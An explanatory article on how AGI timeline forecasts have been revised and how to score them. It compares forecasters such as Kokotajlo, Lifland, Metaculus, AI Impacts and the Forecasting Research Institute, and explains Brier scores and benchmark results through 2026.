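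Hassabis says researchers still have to solve several problems before AGI, including continual learning, memory and more reliable reasoning. These problems help explain what he means by AGI, but they do not provide a test of when it has arrived. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, and listeners cannot tell how much this affects his dates. His statements are still useful as a series because he has used the same term three times in less than a year and moved his forecast earlier each time.

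Someone who forecasts "five to ten years" in 2025 and repeats it in 2026 has moved the forecast a year later, perhaps without noticing. Giving calendar years avoids this, although headlines can still distort them. The Tom's Guide headline, for example, mentions only 2028, the earlier of the two years that Hassabis gave.

A panel median draws on more people but can be harder to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the experts' median for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. They consider that 80% likely, which implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), so their median without the condition is later. A journalist who left out the condition would make the panel look more confident about AGI than it is. When a panel's median changes, readers also need to know whether members revised their forecasts or the panel's membership changed.

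An interactive model can give readers much more of what they need. The AI Futures Project saves each forecaster's settings under a date, and its November post links to Kokotajlo's forecast of 16 August, so readers can check what he believed before METR's report. The settings also help show where forecasters disagree. On the project's blog, Lifland wrote that he and Kokotajlo disagreed about progress after AC mainly because they expected AI's research taste to improve at different speeds. In August Kokotajlo set the parameter for this speed at 3, while Lifland had just raised his from 2.1 to 2.3 because of P-Zero Research's results.

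The model's settings could not explain the whole difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates for AC. Lifland guessed that the largest factor outside the model was a "pure vibes-level difference". Recent progress in coding agents made AC in 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo, but not to Lifland. Copying all of Kokotajlo's settings would therefore not reproduce his final forecast, so the written adjustments matter as much as the settings.

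Saved settings are also of limited use without the version of the model they belong to. In August the group changed how its model estimates current growth in effective compute, and added the time needed to train new systems before they can benefit from better software. The same settings can therefore give different dates before and after the change. The website also has to display some date before a visitor chooses any settings, and many people will take that date to be the forecast, as the coverage in January showed.

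## Checking whether past revisions were right

By December 2026 no AI system had met the definition of an Automated Coder (AC), a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) or TED-AI, so nobody can yet say whose date was closest. Two partial checks are possible. One is to compare forecasters' shorter-term predictions, such as those for benchmark scores and revenue, with the results. The other is to look at how forecasters changed their long-range medians in response to news over several years.

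### Scoring a probability

The usual way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025, which gives superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and experts 0.84. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Experts had given the event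 almost four times the probability, but they scored only slightly better because both groups had thought it very unlikely.

The Brier score is "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%. Saying 90% to sound bold or 50% to sound cautious worsens the expected score to 0.25.

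One bad score proves little, since about one in every 43 events that a forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen. A fair test needs many questions, preferably on unrelated subjects.

A reader can score a forecast date by checking every month whether the milestone has arrived. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 50% chance by November 2027. Interpolating between Lifland's published dates gives roughly 5% and 15% for the same two months. If AC has not arrived by January, Kokotajlo's Brier score will be 0.01 and Lifland's 0.0025, a very small difference. In November Kokotajlo will score 0.25 either way, while Lifland will score 0.02 if AC has still not arrived and 0.72 if it has. Even with medians this different, a useful comparison of the two forecasters therefore takes more than a year.

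### The panel's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The medians for METR's 80% time horizon were:

| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | First horizon of eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
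| General public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The best published horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. With almost eight months of the year left, that was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the other two medians.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies one doubling about every seven months, close to the trend since 2019. At one doubling every four months, the horizon would have reached 6.4 hours by then. The experts' date for eight hours implies much slower growth after December, with one doubling every two and a half to three and a quarter years.

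Part of the miss was bad luck, because the survey opened after Anthropic had released Mythos but before METR had published its score. But the horizon has kept growing. In November, METR measured GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one working week. If that is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is still a quarter or a fifth as long, AI has already reached about the eight hours that the median expert expected for 2030. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

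The panel had done worse on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. In 2025 it forecast what the best score would be at the end of 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel that August, predicted 23%, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

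Mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem like one of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. These are seven famous mathematical questions, six of which were still unsolved at the time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed a solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematicians may take years to validate it. If they validate it, Todd's forecast of 7% by December 2027 will score 0.86.

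### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well.

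His method was to take a forecast made in 2025 and check it against the latest figure. These are some of the results:

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
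| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Three of Todd's five formal forecasts were within his stated range, and the other two were much too slow. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise, because he did not treat a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 20%.

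There is strong evidence that people underestimated progress on mathematics and coding benchmarks, but weaker evidence for Todd's ranking of the groups. He chose the questions himself, and several of them measure nearly the same thing. A better method for training models to solve checkable problems would raise FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon together, so a forecaster who missed that one development would score badly on all three.

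His timing also favours his conclusion. A forecast that AI will reach some score by the end of 2026 can prove too slow at any point before then, but can prove too fast only at the deadline. In October, the settled forecasts for 2026 were therefore mostly the ones that AI had already exceeded. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the frontier companies was still open, and he thought it might prove too high.

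His verdict on company leaders is also generous, since something that takes 18 months instead of six has happened at a third of the predicted speed. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades "the loudest public predictions about AI" and finds a much worse record. By September, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, about the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Dario Amodei's claim that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

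Both results can be right. Predictions that attract attention tend to be extreme, which makes them more likely to fail, and the AI Forecast Ledger counts a claim as a miss even if it comes true a few months late. Todd's questions are mostly about benchmarks and revenue, where AI has done best. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but it was far too fast when Naam compared forecasts with the length of tasks that agents complete at work. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

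### How the long-range medians moved

Three groups outside the AI Futures Project have published dates for something like AGI. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys academics who publish at leading AI conferences, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest survey results. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, hosts *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which is about an early form of AGI, and a companion question about a stronger form. The Forecasting Research Institute has its own panel.

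| Forecaster | Milestone | Median, with the date of the forecast in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2070 (2018), 2050 (early 2020), 2030 (Nov 2020), 2029 (2021), 2027 (Dec 2022), 2028 (Feb 2025), Dec 2030 (Jan 2026), Nov 2028 (Aug 2026) |
| Lifland | AGI | 2060 (2021), 2050 (2022), 2038 (Jan 2024), 2032 (Dec 2024), 2031 (Apr 2025), 2035 (Nov 2025), about mid-2033 (Apr 2026) |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (2016), 2059 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (Dec 2024) |
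| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Oct 2027 (Feb 2025), Apr 2027 (Aug 2025), Oct 2027 (Oct 2025), Aug 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2032 (Feb 2025), Sept 2032 (Mar 2026), Oct 2032 (July 2026) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (spring 2026) |

In 2021, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were 31 years apart. By January 2026 the gap had narrowed to four years, mostly because Lifland moved his forecast earlier. That counts somewhat in favour of Kokotajlo's early forecasts, though the two work together and may have persuaded each other. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's 2021 forecast was late partly because he assumed that people who work on AI are more likely than others to believe in early dates, so he discounted their views.

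Both have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier until the end of 2022, later from February 2025 to January 2026, and then earlier again. Even a long run of moves in one direction would not show whether a forecaster was reacting too slowly or the news kept pointing the same way.

Revisions to a later date are also less informative than revisions to an earlier one, because a median drifts later whenever time passes and the event doesn't happen. For example, in August 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. When 9 January passed without it, the first 25% dropped out, and the median moved to the date that splits the probability between April 2027 and June 2030 in half. That date is November 2028 if the probability is spread evenly over the interval, and somewhat earlier if more of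 it lies near the start.

In July 2026 the actual median was August 2028, 16 months later than it had been less than a year before. The median would have moved about as much if forecasters' opinions had stayed exactly the same, so the change is not evidence of growing doubt about AI.

The academics' dates moved in the opposite direction from this drift. In 2016 they expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years, and in December 2024 they expected it in 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop came from time passing, and the other 19 came from a change of opinion. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. The change is fairly good evidence that the academics' earlier dates were too late, judged by their later forecasts, although each survey reached a different set of people.

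The Institute avoids that problem by asking some of the same people again. The same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, using a ten-level scale where level 8 is a technology as important as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. By spring, the superforecasters also expected both AGI and the eight-hour horizon earlier than the experts did. Todd's ranking, in which superforecasters are the slowest, therefore applies mostly to their older forecasts.

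### Why the same news moved them so differently

Much of the difference comes from which milestone respondents were asked about. In the December 2024 survey, the academics' median forecast was 2042 for machines that do every task better than humans and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Portfolio notes that the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain this 56-year gap. The gap has narrowed from 69 years in 2023.

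The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its question also asks when more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists, so respondents have to predict one another's opinions as well as the technology. According to readers' comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute revised an earlier report after titotal and others criticised how it had presented a question of this kind.

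The Metaculus question on general AI requires a single system to pass several tests. A copy of the question on another forecasting site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, says one test is a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who try to tell the system from a person. Somebody has to run the tests and announce the result, which could happen well after a system is first able to pass them.

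With a looser definition, some researchers think AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an early October Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, which defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it existed, another 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, so the median answer was around 2030. The sample is small, but the difference in definition could easily explain much of the 20-year gap between this answer and the Institute's.

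Survey answers can also be out of date by the time they are published. AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers, when most respondents had seen only the first reasoning models. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses. They think the sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where the organisers looked for respondents.

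All of these surveys and platform medians predate METR's report of 5 November 2026. The Institute's answers date from the spring, the Metaculus medians from July at the latest and the Cybernews answers from October. The groups therefore disagree less about the same evidence than one would infer from the gap between these results and the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a SAR in 2027.

They would probably still disagree if they all answered today, because they trust trends to different degrees. The AI Futures forecasters extend the recent rate and assume AI's help will add to it. The Institute's experts, judging by their answers on time horizons, expected the older, slower rate for the rest of 2026 and a sharp slowdown after that. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's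 own uncertainty. A single median therefore doesn't show that some people on the panel hold views close to Kokotajlo's.

The same project can move two forecasters in opposite directions. In December 2024 Lifland moved his AGI median earlier because the first versions of his new timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected. Two months later Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because an argument from the same project convinced him. Lifland had started from a later date than the work implied, and Kokotajlo from an earlier one.

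### Judging one revision by its parts

Until the milestone arrives, a forecaster's present view is an unreliable way to judge an old revision, because that view can change too. In August 2026 Lifland looked back at April 2025, when his model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he chose 2030. The AI Futures Project quotes him as glad of that choice, because 2030 now looked "more right". In November he moved his SAR median to 2027. A SAR can do everything an AC can, so judged by his November view, the model's December 2028 date probably looks better than his 2030.

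Checking each cause of a revision separately works better. The December 2025 revision, which moved coding automation three to five years later, fixed a bug and added diminishing returns. Those corrections were right regardless of when coding automation arrives. The revision also assumed that time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, but METR's later results put the doubling time at about four months or less, so that assumption moved the date in the wrong direction.

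The largest part of the revision lowered the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it automates coding. If METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, the new estimate was much too low. *AI 2027*'s forecast of AI's help with research by November 2026 was about five months too slow, and the corrected model's forecast was slower still. Fixing a mistake can make a forecast less accurate if the mistake was offsetting another one. The group was still right to fix it, because nobody could have known that the errors would cancel.

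The score for that forecast depends on evidence that outsiders can't see. Kokotajlo's August model gave less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. If the true figure is 1.7x, his Brier score is at least 0.92, about as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Mathematical Olympiad. If it is 1.4x, as Tadepalli's argument about experimental compute implies, the score is below 0.002, which is almost perfect. Few other people had made numerical forecasts of such an acceleration. In a pilot study with the Institute, METR (2025) asked only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to predict it.

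A good record on technology may also not carry over to other subjects. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason and a largest training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024. Most of the story's political and cultural predictions failed. Nardo argues that politics, the economy and culture now have more influence on how AI develops, and that methods such as extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart work badly for them. Kokotajlo's record is therefore a better reason to trust his dates for a world in which nobody slows AI down than to trust his judgement of whether somebody will.
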